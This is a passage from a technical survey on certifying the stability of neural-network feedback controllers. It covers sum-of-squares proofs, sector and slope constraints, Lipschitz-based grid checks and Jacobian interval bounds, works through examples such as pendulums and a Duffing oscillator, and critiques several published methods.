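The last two terms are zero by the neuron equations, and the term before them is a product of two factors that the inequalities make non-negative. The right-hand side is therefore at least 2(1 − ρ)x². This certifies every interval x² ≤ ρ with ρ < 1, and writing the controller as a network does not shrink the certified region.

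The proof needs the product (y₁ − x)(y₂ + x). The two equations alone allow y₁ = y₂ = 0 at every state, which would switch the controller off. Separate multipliers for the inequalities don't rule this out when V = x². Near the origin, −V′ contains −2x², the equations have no x² term to offset it, and the neuron inequalities can contribute only terms of third order or higher. A proof may therefore need products of the network's constraints even when those constraints describe the network exactly.

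### Sector and slope constraints

The tanh function satisfies no polynomial equation, so its description has to be approximate. A common choice is a sector constraint, which places the output between two lines through the origin:

(y − αv)(βv − y) ≥ 0.

Both ReLU and tanh lie in the sector from α = 0 to β = 1. The sector bound requires one quadratic inequality per neuron, but it is much looser than the exact ReLU encoding. In the one-state example, it allows y₁ = y₂ = 0, so a proof would have to cover u = 0 as well as the true controller. The plant is unstable without input, so no certificate can exist under this bound, even with a higher degree or a better solver.

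Restricting the analysis to a smaller region tightens the sector bound on tanh. If the neuron's input stays between −r and r, tanh lies above the line of slope α = tanh(r)/r for positive inputs and below it for negative ones. For the controller u = −2 tanh(x) on the same plant, the weakest controller in the sector is u = −2αx. This gives x′ = (1 − 2α)x + x³, so V = x² decreases as long as 2α > 1 + r². The condition holds up to r ≈ 0.81, exactly where the true region of attraction ends. The sector bound adds no conservatism here because its lower line meets tanh at the edge of the region, where the cubic term is strongest.

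In a deeper network, the input ranges of later neurons are not known in advance. Interval bound propagation estimates them by passing a box of states through the network layer by layer and recording the smallest and largest value each neuron could take. These ranges tend to widen with depth, which loosens the sectors. Newton and Papachristodoulou (2023), in *Sparse polynomial optimisation for neural network verification*, describe two ways to tighten the encoding. Two overlapping sectors follow the bend in tanh more closely than one, but require twice as many inequalities. For ReLU, if a neuron's input range lies entirely on one side of zero, the equality y = 0 or y = v can replace an inequality.

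Slope constraints compare two neurons. Because tanh and ReLU have slopes between 0 and 1, the difference between two outputs lies between zero and the difference between the inputs. These constraints rule out some combinations that the sector constraints allow, but there is one for every pair of neurons, or 300 for a network of 25. Newton and Papachristodoulou omit them because there are so many and because they link distant layers. The remaining constraints each involve only neighbouring layers, so the solver can split one large matrix condition into several smaller ones.

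### Nonlinear plants in continuous time

Earlier stability proofs for neural controllers mostly used quadratic constraints and either assumed a linear plant or replaced the plant's nonlinear terms with sectors too. Newton and Papachristodoulou (2022), in *Stability of Non-linear Neural Feedback Loops using Sum of Squares*, keep polynomial plants as they are, work in continuous time, and allow a higher-degree Lyapunov function V and higher-degree multipliers. Their procedure computes the neuron ranges for a box of states, then searches for V and the multipliers. If the search fails, it tries a smaller region. If it succeeds, a further program finds the largest sublevel set of V that fits inside the region.

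Their first example is a Duffing oscillator, a mass on a spring that stiffens as it stretches:

x₁′ = x₂, x₂′ = −x₁ − x₂ − x₁³ + u.

The controller has two layers of two ReLU neurons each. A Lyapunov function V of degree four, with multipliers of degree two, proves that every trajectory converges to the origin. Replacing the cubic term with a sector reduced the verified region to a circle of radius 0.2, which shows the benefit of using the exact plant model. Discrete-time conditions made the program too large to prove global stability. The example is an easy test of the controller because the oscillator is globally stable without one, so the proof only has to show that the network does not destabilize it.

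The other two plants are unstable without control, and both controllers have five layers of five tanh neurons. For one of them, a three-state polynomial plant, Newton and Papachristodoulou computed neuron ranges on a cube of side six and certified a region using a quadratic V. They describe this region as a good approximation of the true one, which they found by exhaustive search.

The third plant is an inverted pendulum with a mass of 0.15 kg, a length of 0.5 m and a torque limit of 1 Nm. Here they do use a sector for a plant nonlinearity, the difference between the angle and its sine. With a V of degree four, on a box of ±0.3 radians and ±1.4 radians per second, they certify a region that is visibly larger in their plot than the one from a method based on Zames–Falb multipliers, though they don't give areas. These multipliers are a robust-control tool that uses the limited slope of the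 activation. Two other published methods found no solution for this controller. A separate quadratic V, on a smaller box, covers every pendulum length from 0.2 to 0.8 m.

As printed, the pendulum proof models the torque limit by requiring u to lie between −1 and 1. If u is the network's raw output, this constraint excludes the states where the actuator saturates, so the proof doesn't cover them. Two extra ReLU neurons would encode the saturation exactly.

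### Activations designed for polynomial proofs

A designer who has not yet trained the network can avoid the approximation by choosing an activation that satisfies a polynomial equation. *Rational Neural Network Controllers* (Newton and Papachristodoulou, 2023) proposes Rtanh, a ratio of polynomials. *Improved Sum-of-Squares Stability Verification of Neural-Network-Based Controllers* (Detailleur, Ducard and Onder, 2025) uses square roots to imitate tanh and softplus, ln(1 + eᵛ), which is a smooth version of ReLU.

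| Replacement for | Formula | Exact polynomial description |
|---|---|---|
| tanh (Rtanh) | 4v/(v² + 4) | y(v² + 4) = 4v |
| tanh (square root) | cv/√(1 + c²v²) | y²(1 + c²v²) = c²v², vy ≥ 0 |
| softplus | v/2 + √(c + v²/4) | y(y − v) = c, y ≥ 0, y ≥ v |

The softplus replacement has the same description as ReLU, except that a positive constant c replaces zero. Detailleur and colleagues plot it with c = (ln 2)², which makes it equal softplus at v = 0. For tanh they use c = 1.171.

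Newton and Papachristodoulou took an existing pendulum controller with five layers of five tanh neurons, replaced every tanh with Rtanh, and computed the certified region again with a V of degree four. The region's area rose from 0.94 to 58. Some of this gain may not come from the tighter description, because the new activation also changes the controller and hence the true region of attraction. Rtanh reaches 1 at v = 2 and then falls back towards zero, whereas tanh and the square-root replacement keep rising towards 1.

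For a network already trained with tanh, Detailleur and colleagues suggest describing each activation's output as y = replacement + δ, with a fixed bound on the size of δ. Unlike a local sector, this description needs no ranges for the neurons. Used alone, however, it allows a nonzero output at zero input, which could move the equilibrium and would generally prevent a proof of convergence to it. Adding a sector constraint would fix this, because a sector forces y = 0 when the input v is 0.

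### Recurrent networks and richer Lyapunov functions

Unlike the layered networks considered so far, a recurrent equilibrium network allows loops, so that its neuron outputs λ solve

λ = φ(Dλ + Ex + b),

where φ applies the activations, D and E are weight matrices and b is a constant vector. The network may also have a memory that carries over from one time step to the next. Detailleur, Wahby and colleagues (2025), in *Contributions to Semialgebraic-Set-Based Stability Verification of Dynamical Systems with Neural-Network-Based Controllers*, prove that the polynomial encoding carries over to this class. The constraints state the relation between each neuron's input and output without computing them in order, so loops cause no difficulty. The memory joins the plant's state. One must still check that the equation has exactly one solution. This holds if the activations have slopes between 0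 and 1 and 2Λ − ΛD − DᵀΛ is positive definite for some positive diagonal matrix Λ.

The same paper lets V depend on the neuron outputs as well as the state. With ReLU neurons, even a V that is quadratic in these variables is piecewise quadratic in the state, and its formula can change where the controller's does. V can also include the constraint expressions, such as ReLU(x₁ − 1), which is never negative and is zero near the origin.

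More freedom in choosing the function can admit one that is nonnegative and decreasing even though the system is unstable. Detailleur and colleagues give the example of x⁺ = 2x on the set x² ≤ ¼. The function V = (x² − 4)²/5 is never negative, and it decreases at every step from a nonzero state in the set. But V has a local maximum at the origin, so it decreases as the state moves away. One remedy is to admit only functions with a minimum at the origin.

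The other remedy is to prove that the set itself is invariant. If V is non-negative and falls by at least ‖x‖² at each step, the sum of ‖x‖² along a trajectory that stays in the set cannot exceed V's starting value. ‖x‖² must then shrink to zero, so the state converges to the origin whatever shape V has. Their algorithm therefore searches for V and an invariant set σ(x) ≤ α together. It fixes σ and enlarges α, then fixes some multipliers and adjusts σ, requiring the new set to contain the old one. It starts from a small ellipse computed from the linearised closed loop.

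Both 2025 papers report the same two examples. The first is a mass on a spring with a bounded damping force. Its controller combines two softplus replacements into a smooth, bounded version of a linear regulator. The discrete-time model is implicit because the next state appears on both sides of its update equation. Detailleur and colleagues rewrite the model as an equilibrium network with five neurons and prove global stability with a V of degree four.

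The second example is

x₁⁺ = x₁ + 0.1x₂, x₂⁺ = 1.05x₂ + 0.1 sat(u),

where sat clips u to the range from −1 to 1. No controller can stabilise this plant globally, since the clipped input cannot bring x₂ back once its size reaches 2. The controller is a ReLU network with two hidden layers of five neurons, trained on 62,500 samples from a model predictive controller, which chooses each input by optimising over the next ten steps. Two more ReLU neurons reproduce the clipping. The algorithm stopped after seven iterations, when the solver's numerical tolerance made a program appear infeasible. From the coefficients in the paper, the boundary of the certified set crosses each axis about 0.9 from the origin. The set is smaller than the region where the predictive controller has a solution, but it includes some states outside that region. A controller can thus converge from states where the one it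 imitates is undefined.

### Designing a rational controller

Newton and Papachristodoulou go further and let the SOS program choose the controller. In the simplest version the plant is x′ = f(x) + g(x)u and the controller is u = p(x)/q(x), with p and q unknown polynomials. They treat u as a separate variable, tied to the state by p − qu = 0, and require that

−∇V · (f + gu) − (p − qu) is a sum of squares.

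An equation's multiplier can normally be any polynomial, but the paper fixes it at 1. This makes the condition jointly linear in V, p and q, so one convex program can search for all three. The paper also extends the method to networks in which every neuron is a ratio of polynomials, and shows simulated trajectories converging for a one-state and a three-state plant.

With the fixed multiplier, the method's requirements contradict each other at the equilibrium, where ∇V = 0 and, because the plant needs no input, p = 0. The expression then reduces to q(0)u, which is non-negative for both positive and negative u only if q(0) = 0, but the method requires q to be nonzero everywhere. Actuator limits don't remove the contradiction because they still allow inputs of both signs, and the network version has the same problem in its last layer. A solver that works to a finite tolerance may still return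 a tiny positive q(0) and report success, so a controller found this way needs a separate proof, with p and q fixed and the multiplier free.

### Could a polynomial proof include a lidar?

Yang and colleagues certify a neural controller for a quadrotor that relies on lidar, and argue that SOS methods cannot handle this sensor. Each beam returns clamp(y/cos(θ − φ), 0, 5), where y is now the height, θ the tilt of the quadrotor and φ the fixed angle of the beam. The cosine, division and clamp are not polynomials, but each has an exact polynomial description.

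For the cosine, take s = sin θ and c = cos θ as variables, as with the pendulum earlier. Because φ is a constant,

d = cos(θ − φ) = c cos φ + s sin φ

is linear in s and c. For the division, add a variable r with rd = y. The clamp is a difference of two ReLU functions, ReLU(r) − ReLU(r − 5), and each has the exact encoding given above. One beam therefore costs three new variables, three equations and four inequalities.

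The encoding is valid only where d is not zero. At d = 0 with y > 0, no r satisfies rd = y, so the proof would leave out that state without warning. The certified region must therefore keep every beam away from the horizontal, for example by requiring d ≥ 0.1. If the region is small enough that every reading lies between 0 and 5, the clamp is unnecessary and the encoding needs only r.

The main obstacle is the size of the SOS program. Suppose the plant has seven variables after the substitution, the lidar has six beams and the controller has 16 ReLU neurons. The proof then involves 7 + 18 + 16 = 41 variables. A general polynomial of degree four in seven variables needs a Gram matrix with 36 rows, but one in 41 variables needs 903 rows, or about 408,000 separate entries. Lower degrees and sparsity would reduce this, but they might rule out the products of constraints that even the one-state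 example needed. The examples solved above have at most three states and 25 neurons, and none includes a sensor model of this kind. SOS can represent the lidar, but current solvers may well be unable to certify the whole closed loop.

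## Lipschitz constants: checking a grid of states with a margin

A Lipschitz check needs only the values of the expression F at finitely many states and a bound L on how fast F can change between them, whereas an SOS proof needs a polynomial description of every part of the closed loop. The controller can therefore be a large neural network, a lookup table or a program that solves an optimisation problem at every step. The plant can be a learned model, or a machine that engineers can run and measure but cannot describe with equations. A lidar sensor does not need a polynomial model either, because it affects the proof only through L and the values of F.

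### From one sample to a whole cell

The Lipschitz constant of F on a set is the smallest L for which

|F(x) − F(y)| ≤ L‖x − y‖ for every x and y in the set.

To prove that F is positive on a region, divide the region into cells and evaluate F at one sample c in each. Let d be the distance from c to the farthest point of its cell. If F(c) > Ld, then F is positive on the whole cell, because every x in the cell satisfies

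F(x) ≥ F(c) − L‖x − c‖ ≥ F(c) − Ld > 0.

The sample must satisfy the condition with a margin of at least Ld. Any upper bound on the true constant can serve as L, though a looser bound requires a larger margin. A value below the true constant invalidates the proof. Placing the sample at the centre of the cell minimises d, which is then w√n/2 for a cube of side w in n dimensions.

A fine enough grid proves or disproves every claim except those where the minimum of F is exactly zero. If F is at least m > 0 throughout the region, every grid with d < m/L passes. If F is negative at some state, it is also negative nearby, so a fine enough grid includes a sample where F is negative. The number of samples grows exponentially with the number of state variables.

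### The one-state example: 37 cells

For x′ = −x + x³ and V = x², the expression is F(x) = 2x² − 2x⁴. Its slope is 4x − 8x³. Between x = 0.1 and x = 0.9, the slope is steepest at 0.9, where it equals −2.232, so L = 2.232.

If N equal cells cover the interval, each has half-width d = 0.4/N. The first sample, at 0.1 + d, has the smallest value of F, so it determines whether the check passes.

| Cells | d | F at the first sample | Margin Ld | Result |
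|---|---|---|---|---|
| 36 | 0.01111 | 0.02439 | 0.02480 | fails |
| 37 | 0.01081 | 0.02426 | 0.02413 | passes |

F takes the same values at x and −x, so another 37 cells cover the states from −0.9 to −0.1.

Most of these cells are much smaller than they need to be. With the same L, six cells of unequal width are enough if their boundaries are at 0.1, 0.12, 0.15, 0.2, 0.3, 0.55 and 0.9. The last is more than 17 times as wide as the first. Near the equilibrium, F is roughly 2x², so it shrinks with the square of the distance, while the margin shrinks only in proportion to the cell's width. If the check starts at a small distance r from the equilibrium instead of 0.1, the number of equal cells needed grows like 1/r² as r shrinks. Starting at 0.01 takes about 4,900 equal cells.

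Unequal cells reduce this growth to 1/r. Using a separate Lipschitz constant for each cell reduces it much further, because F is nearly flat close to the equilibrium. The outer edge of each cell can then be slightly more than twice as far from the equilibrium as its inner edge, so the number of cells grows only with the logarithm of 1/r.

### Why the equilibrium has to be left out

F is zero at the equilibrium, so a sound check has to reject any cell that contains it.

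The 74 cells therefore prove that V falls whenever the state is between 0.1 and 0.9 from the origin, so every trajectory that starts within 0.9 of the origin ends up within 0.1 and stays there. Convergence to the origin needs a separate argument for the inner interval. When |x| ≤ 0.1, the term 2x⁴ is at most 0.02x², so V′ ≤ −1.98x².

*Universal Approximation of Maximal Lyapunov Functions with Anchored Neural Networks* (2026) splits its proof in the same way. In a small neighbourhood of the origin, it bounds how much the smaller terms can disturb the leading part of the decrease condition, and it uses a numerical solver to check the surrounding shell. In *Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks*, Wei, Krishnamurthy and Khorrami (2026) exclude a ball around the origin and prove the weaker claim that trajectories eventually remain close to the origin. Their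 plants face disturbances that never die away, so exact convergence would usually be impossible.

With a single state, dividing F by x² also removes the difficulty. The quotient F/x² = 2 − 2x² is positive at the origin and has Lipschitz constant 3.6 on the interval from 0 to 0.9, so two cells are enough to check the whole interval, including the equilibrium. With more states, F/‖x‖² usually approaches different values along different directions into the origin, so it has no Lipschitz constant there.

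### Bounding the constant of a neural network

A network's steepest slope can't be read off a formula, but it can be bounded. The simplest bound is the product of the spectral norms of the weight matrices. The spectral norm ‖W‖ is the largest factor by which W can stretch a vector. ReLU and tanh never increase the difference between two inputs, so a layer multiplies that difference by at most ‖W‖, and the whole network multiplies it by at most the product of the layers' norms.

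The product can be too large even for two neurons. Take the network

u = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 1),

which clamps x to the range from 0 to 1. Its steepest slope is 1. The first weight matrix is the column (1, 1) and the second is the row (1, −1). Both have norm √2, so the product is 2. The first matrix stretches most when both neurons respond together, but the second then cancels their responses, and the product ignores this. Chaining ten of these clamps still gives a clamp with constant 1, but the product rises to 1,024.

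LipSDP, which Fazlyab, Robey and colleagues published in 2019, replaces the product with a semidefinite program. It uses the slope constraints that SOS proofs also use. Compare two inputs that differ by Δx. If the input of neuron i changes by Δvᵢ and its output by Δyᵢ, then Δyᵢ(Δvᵢ − Δyᵢ) ≥ 0, because the neuron's slope lies between 0 and 1. For one hidden layer with output matrix W₂, the program looks for the smallest ρ and for multipliers tᵢ ≥ 0 such that

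ρ‖Δx‖² − ‖W₂Δy‖² − Σ tᵢΔyᵢ(Δvᵢ − Δyᵢ) ≥ 0

for every Δx and Δy. The network's output then changes by at most √ρ‖Δx‖. For the clamp, let the input change by p and the two neuron outputs by a and b. With both multipliers equal to 2 and ρ = 1, the left-hand side is

p² − (a − b)² − 2a(p − a) − 2b(p − b) = (p − a − b)²,

which is never negative. This proves the exact constant, 1.

LipSDP can also be loose, because its slope constraints treat each neuron separately. The controller u = −2x, written earlier as −2ReLU(x) + 2ReLU(−x), has Lipschitz constant 2. Its two neurons are never active together, but the slope constraints allow both to have slope 1 at once, which would give the controller a slope of −4. LipSDP therefore cannot give a bound below 4, which is also the product of the norms.

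Computing the bound over a single cell makes it tighter here. Between 0.1 and 0.9, the second neuron's input is always negative, so its output is constant and the remaining neuron gives the exact Lipschitz constant, 2. For deeper networks, bound propagation gives each neuron's input range, which determines a range for its slope. Fewer neurons change state within a smaller cell, so the bound tightens as the cells shrink, but the program must compute a new constant for each cell.

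| Network | True constant | Product of norms | LipSDP | Local bound on 0.1 to 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 1) | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| −2ReLU(x) + 2ReLU(−x) | 2 | 4 | 4 | 2 |

### From the parts to the Lyapunov condition

The check needs the constant of F, which combines the plant, the controller and V. In continuous time F = −∇V · f(x, π(x)). Between two states, F can change because the gradient changes or because the velocity changes. Adding the two effects gives

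L ≤ H·C + L_V(L_x + L_u·L_π).

L_V is the Lipschitz constant of V, H is the Lipschitz constant of its gradient, and C is the highest speed of the closed loop in the region. L_x and L_u are the plant's Lipschitz constants with respect to the state and the input, and L_π is the controller's. Wei and colleagues add terms for disturbances to this formula. The formula requires V to have a gradient with a finite Lipschitz constant, which rules out most ReLU networks because their gradients jump at the kinks.

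For the one-state example between 0.1 and 0.9, the numbers are H = 2, C = 0.385, L_V = 1.8, L_x = 3.43, L_u = 1 and L_π = 2. The formula gives L ≤ 10.54, almost five times the true value.

| Source of L | L | Equal cells needed |
|---|---|---|
| Slope of F itself | 2.232 | 37 |
| Formula, exact controller constant (2) | 10.54 | 206 |
| Formula, product of norms (4) | 14.14 | 278 |

Most of the loss comes from adding the plant's constant of 3.43 to the controller's constant of 2, as if the two always pushed in the same direction. The controller's −2x opposes the plant's x + x³, so the closed loop has a constant of only 1.43. A stabilising controller works by opposing the plant, so we should expect this loss whenever the formula treats them separately.

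The product L_V·L_u·L_π also multiplies the errors in its factors. If each factor is double its true value, the product is eight times too large. Extra states make this worse, because the number of grid cells grows as L^n for n states. With six states, an L that is 4.7 times too large requires about 11,000 times as many cells.

In discrete time, F = V(x) − V(f(x, π(x))) and the bound is

L ≤ L_V(1 + L_x + L_u·L_π).

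This version needs no gradient, so V can be a ReLU network, but the bound becomes very loose when the time step is short. For example, if x⁺ = 0.9x and V = |x|, then F = 0.1|x| has Lipschitz constant 0.1, but the bound is 1.9 even with the exact closed-loop constant, 0.9. If a shorter time step changes the closed loop to x⁺ = 0.99x, F falls to 0.01|x| while the bound rises to 1.99. The grid then has to be about ten times finer, although the underlying motion is the same. Bounding the derivative of F as a whole avoids much of this loss.

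### Networks with a prescribed constant

A designer can also fix the constant before training. Wei and colleagues describe three kinds of layer, all of the form Uσ(Wx + b), that never increase the difference between two inputs, whatever their trainable parameters.

| Layer | U | W |
|---|---|---|
| Spectral normalization | I | a free matrix divided by its spectral norm |
| Orthogonal | I | a matrix with orthonormal rows or columns |
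| Sandwich | √2AᵀΨ | √2Ψ⁻¹B |

In the sandwich layer, Ψ is a positive diagonal matrix, and A and B satisfy AAᵀ + BBᵀ = I. To see why its constant is at most 1, let the input change by Δ, and let z be the resulting change in the activations' outputs, multiplied by Ψ. The slope constraints give ‖z‖² ≤ √2zᵀBΔ. The squared change in the layer's output is 2zᵀAAᵀz = 2‖z‖² − 2‖Bᵀz‖², which is at most

2√2zᵀBΔ − 2‖Bᵀz‖² = ‖Δ‖² − ‖Δ − √2Bᵀz‖² ≤ ‖Δ‖².

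Scaling the network's input and output each by √γ gives any desired Lipschitz constant γ. Wei and colleagues also subtract the network's output at the origin, which leaves the constant unchanged.

Spectral normalization and orthogonal layers limit the product of the layers' norms, which can exceed the network's Lipschitz constant, so they exclude some functions that have the permitted constant. The clamp to [0, 1] has constant 1, but a network with one hidden ReLU layer and both norms at most 1 can produce a clamp of at most half the height. For the full clamp, some neurons must supply a slope of 1 between 0 and 1, and others must cancel it outside that interval with a slope of −1. The sizes of these slopes add up to 2, but their sum cannot exceed the product of the norms. Raising γ to 2 allows the full clamp, but the certified constant is then twice the true one. A sandwich layer represents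 the clamp exactly, with Ψ = I and the columns B = (1, 1)/√2 and A = (1, −1)/√2.

A small Lipschitz constant restricts V less than it restricts the controller. Multiplying a Lyapunov function by a positive number gives another Lyapunov function, so one can always scale V down to meet a limit, but a controller needs enough gain to overcome the plant. In the one-state example, x′ = x + x³ + u, a controller that is zero at the origin cannot stabilise the plant if its constant is 1 or less, and stabilising it from states as far as 0.9 from the origin requires a constant above 1.81. Wei and colleagues set each controller's limit at or slightly above the gain of a linear-quadratic regulator, which gives limits of 38 for a pendulum and 84 for a cart-pole, a cart that balances a pole.

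Scaling V down does not make the proof easier either, because F and L shrink by the same factor. In experiments that also used second-derivative bounds, Wei and colleagues reduced V's constant from 1 to 0.5. The time for the decrease check fell from 506 to 293 seconds for a six-state quadrotor and from 9.5 to 5.1 hours for an eight-state robot arm. But they warn that such speedups can be misleading, because their program stops at a fixed absolute tolerance and so checks a smaller V less precisely relative to its size.

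### Learned Lyapunov functions on a pendulum

Richards, Berkenkamp and Krause (2018), in *The Lyapunov Neural Network*, applied the grid check to Lyapunov functions that are neural networks. They credit the check to earlier work by Berkenkamp and colleagues on safe reinforcement learning, which took V from the learning problem's cost function. The sublevel sets of such a V may fit the region of attraction badly, so Richards and colleagues train V to fit the region.

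Their candidate is V(x) = φ(x)ᵀφ(x), where φ is a network that maps only the origin to zero. To guarantee this, they never let a layer be narrower than the one before, and they build each weight matrix so that it sends no nonzero vector to zero. V is then positive away from the origin for any weights. For the decrease condition, they require at each grid point that

V(x⁺) − V(x) < −Lτ,

where τ measures the spacing of the grid.

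The test plant is a simulated inverted pendulum with a time step of 0.01 seconds. A linear-quadratic regulator controls it through a motor with limited torque, so the pendulum falls if it leans too far. In each training round, the program visits grid points in order of increasing V to find the largest sublevel set that passes the check. It then simulates states just outside this set, labels those that enter it as safe, and adjusts V so that the safe states lie inside a chosen sublevel set and the others outside. When V was a network with three layers of 64 tanh neurons, the certified set grew over 18 rounds to cover most of the region of attraction.

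It was larger than the sets from a quadratic V and from a degree-six SOS candidate. The comparison is unfair to SOS because Richards and colleagues computed that candidate for a pendulum without a torque limit, then tested it on one with a limit. They argue that SOS cannot handle the kink that the limit introduces, but the exact ReLU encoding described earlier can.

The equilibrium caused problems here too. The certified set sometimes shrank during training, usually because V stopped decreasing near the origin, where both V and its change per step are almost flat. Richards and colleagues therefore penalized violations heavily and divided the penalty by V(x) to give states near the origin more weight. This improves the candidate, but the condition with a margin still cannot hold at the origin. They do not report L, the grid spacing or the size of any neighbourhood they left out. Such a short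 time step could require a very fine grid, so without these details it is hard to judge how strict their check was.

### Fewer samples and better constants

Later methods are designed to avoid sampling the whole region as densely as its hardest part requires. In *Certifying Lyapunov Stability of Black-Box Nonlinear Systems via Counterexample Guided Synthesis*, Hsieh, Waga and Suenaga (2025) study closed-loop systems that they can sample but have no equations for. Their method assumes a valid Lipschitz bound L_f for the dynamics and can use smaller bounds for particular regions if available.

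Their method bounds ∇V · f directly, without first building a model of the dynamics. Since V is a known formula, one such bound around a sample x̄ is

∇V(x) · f(x) ≤ ∇V(x) · f(x̄) + ‖∇V(x)‖·L_f·‖x − x̄‖.

The right-hand side contains no unknown function, so a computer can check its sign throughout the surrounding region. The bound also has no H·C term because it uses the exact gradient at every state.

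The program proposes a V that fits the samples so far, then looks for a state where the proof fails. If it finds one, it samples the dynamics there and proposes a new V, so samples accumulate where the decrease is hardest to prove. An earlier method by Zhou and colleagues used nine million evenly spaced samples for the Van der Pol oscillator. Hsieh and colleagues needed a few thousand for systems with two or three states, and in the best case less than 0.01% as many as Zhou's method. The underlying optimisation method guarantees that the search ends, either with a valid V or with a proof that the set of valid coefficients is empty or too small to contain a ball of a chosen small radius.

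*Sample Efficient Certification of Discrete-Time Control Barrier Functions* (Mulagaleti and Del Prete, 2025) reduced one barrier-function check from about 2.8 million samples to 274,000 by sampling less densely away from the boundary.

Two papers from 2026 keep the regular grid but differ in how they obtain L. *Neural Vector Lyapunov-Razumikhin Certificates for Delayed Interconnected Systems* applies the check to networks of plants that react to one another with a delay. It derives each plant's Lipschitz constant from the plant's equations, for example by bounding the Jacobian. It computes each learned function's constant with a method that guarantees an upper bound, so the check gives a proof if the equations are right.

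*Lipschitz-Guided Machine Learning Framework for Accelerating Transient Stability Analysis* (2026) checks a neural Lyapunov function for a railway's power supply, using an estimated Lipschitz constant and the margin L_V(1 + L_f)h, where h is the largest distance from any state to its nearest grid point. If the estimate is too low, the check is unsound. The margin formula is for a discrete-time difference. If the paper is checking the continuous-time derivative ∇V · f, the formula lacks the term H·C and can be far too small. For example, a plant that moves at a constant speed of 100 has L_f = 0. With V = x² on the interval from −1 to 1, the formula gives a constant of 2, but the time derivative of V is 200x, which has a Lipschitz constant of 200.

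## Jacobian and second-derivative bounds

A Lipschitz constant limits how fast the control inputs can change with the state, but doesn't show the direction of the change. The Jacobian is the matrix of partial derivatives of the control inputs with respect to the states, so each entry is the sensitivity of one input to one state. An interval bound on an entry limits the size of that sensitivity and, if it excludes zero, also shows whether the input rises or falls as the state increases.

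A Lipschitz bound on the controller, even with u(0) = 0, cannot certify stability for a plant that is unstable without input, because the zero controller satisfies both conditions. For example, if the plant is x′ = x + x³ + u and the controller's slope is at most 2.5 in magnitude, then u = 0 and u = 2.5x are both allowed, and both leave the origin unstable. A grid check avoids this problem only by also evaluating the controller at every sample.

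Now suppose we know that the slope lies between −2.5 and −1.5. By the mean value theorem, u = −kx at each state, where k is between 1.5 and 2.5 and may differ from state to state. With V = x²,

V′ = 2x²(1 + x² − k) ≤ −2x²(½ − x²),

so V falls whenever 0 < |x| < √0.5, or about 0.71. No method could certify more from these facts, because u = −1.5x also fits them and has equilibria at ±0.71. The proof needs no samples and no gap around the equilibrium, since the bound shrinks with x² just as V′ does.

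Using one slope interval for a whole region can make the certified region smaller than the true one. For u = −2 tanh(x), the slope is weakest at the edge of the region. If we assume that weakest slope everywhere, the proof reaches |x| ≈ 0.62, but the true region of attraction extends to about 0.81. The sector bound recovered the full region because it uses the average slope between the origin and the state. Bounding the slope separately on short pieces and averaging the results would close the gap.

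### One matrix inequality for a family of controllers

With several states and inputs, suppose the sensitivity of input i to state j lies between lᵢⱼ and hᵢⱼ. If π(0) = 0, then π(x) = K(x)x, where K(x) is the average of the Jacobian along the straight line from the origin to x. Every entry of K(x) lies in its interval. With a linear plant x′ = Ax + Bu, the closed loop therefore obeys x′ = (A + BK)x at each instant, for some K in a box of gain matrices. V = xᵀPx falls for all of them if

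(A + BK)ᵀP + P(A + BK) is negative definite for every K in the box.

This expression is linear in K, so checking the corners of the box is enough, as long as the same P works for all of them. But with two inputs and six states, the box already has 2¹², or 4,096, corners.

Jin and Lavaei (2018), in *Stability-certified reinforcement learning*, use multipliers instead of corners. Let qᵢⱼ be the part of input i that comes from state j, so that uᵢ is the sum of qᵢⱼ over j. The interval then becomes a quadratic constraint,

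(qᵢⱼ − lᵢⱼxⱼ)(hᵢⱼxⱼ − qᵢⱼ) ≥ 0.

V falls for the whole family if there are multipliers λᵢⱼ ≥ 0 for which

2xᵀP(Ax + Bu) + Σ λᵢⱼ(qᵢⱼ − lᵢⱼxⱼ)(hᵢⱼxⱼ − qᵢⱼ) < 0

whenever x and q are not both zero. The left-hand side is quadratic in x and q, so this is a single matrix inequality, with 18 rows for two inputs and six states. It is linear in P and the multipliers, so a semidefinite program can find them. It can be more conservative than checking every corner.

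For the one-state plant, with its cubic term included, the multiplier 2 gives

V′ + 2(u + 2.5x)(−1.5x − u) = −2(u + 1.5x)² − x²(1 − 2x²).

The product on the left is non-negative for every controller in the family, so V falls up to √0.5, as before.

### Certifying a controller while it learns

Reinforcement learning keeps changing a controller's weights, so a proof about one set of weights would soon be out of date. Jin and Lavaei's inequality contains only the intervals, so the same proof holds throughout training as long as the sensitivities stay inside those intervals.

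Their plant has a linear part, which must be stable without the learned controller, and a nonlinear part, which they describe with another quadratic constraint in the same matrix inequality. The input is u = π(x) + e, where e is the random exploration that the learner adds. They prove that the total squared size of the state over time is at most γ² times that of e. For each set of intervals, they start with a small γ and raise it until the semidefinite program has a solution.

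Intervals can also show which sensitivities are zero. Jin and Lavaei give the example of a function with outputs tanh(0.5x₁) − ax₁ and sin(x₂), where a is unknown but at most 0.1 in size. Its Lipschitz constant is 1. The intervals also show that the first output depends only on x₁, with a slope between −0.1 and 0.6, and that the second depends only on x₂. This is useful in decentralised control, where each controller receives only some of the measurements.

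With more than one state, the ordinary Lipschitz constraint is not a special case of the paper's constraint, although the paper presents it as one. If we know only that a controller has Lipschitz constant L, each of its n partial derivatives lies between −L and L, but these intervals allow a gradient of length L√n. The Lipschitz constraint can therefore be tighter when we don't know the sign of any partial derivative or that any of them is zero.

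For linear plants, Jin and Lavaei show why their test can be conservative. It treats the parts qᵢⱼ as independent of one another and limits each part's total energy over time rather than its value at every instant, which enlarges the family of controllers the test covers. If the closed loop is stable for every controller in the enlarged family, the matrix inequality has a solution. The test is therefore conservative only when the enlarged family contains a destabilising controller and the original family does not.

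Requiring a stable plant is stricter than necessary. For example, the plant x′ = x + u is unstable, but the inequality holds for slopes between −2.5 and −1.5, with P = 1 and a multiplier of 1. The assumption that π(0) = 0 matters more. If the network's output at the equilibrium drifts from zero during training, it adds a constant input whose total energy grows without limit over time.

The two test problems are aircraft flying in formation and frequency control in a power grid. Each aircraft has a horizontal position z and a roll angle θ that obey

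z″ = v, θ″ = 10(sin θ + v).

A fixed feedback law stabilises the speed and angle, and the learned controller adds an input based on the distances to neighbouring aircraft. During training, the program scales down every layer's weights whenever the network's Lipschitz constant exceeds the certified limit. Jin and Lavaei report that the controllers performed well within the certified range and that learning remained stable over long runs. The scaling limits the size of the sensitivities but not their sign, so it suits a plant that another controller has already stabilised.

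### Contraction: when all trajectories converge

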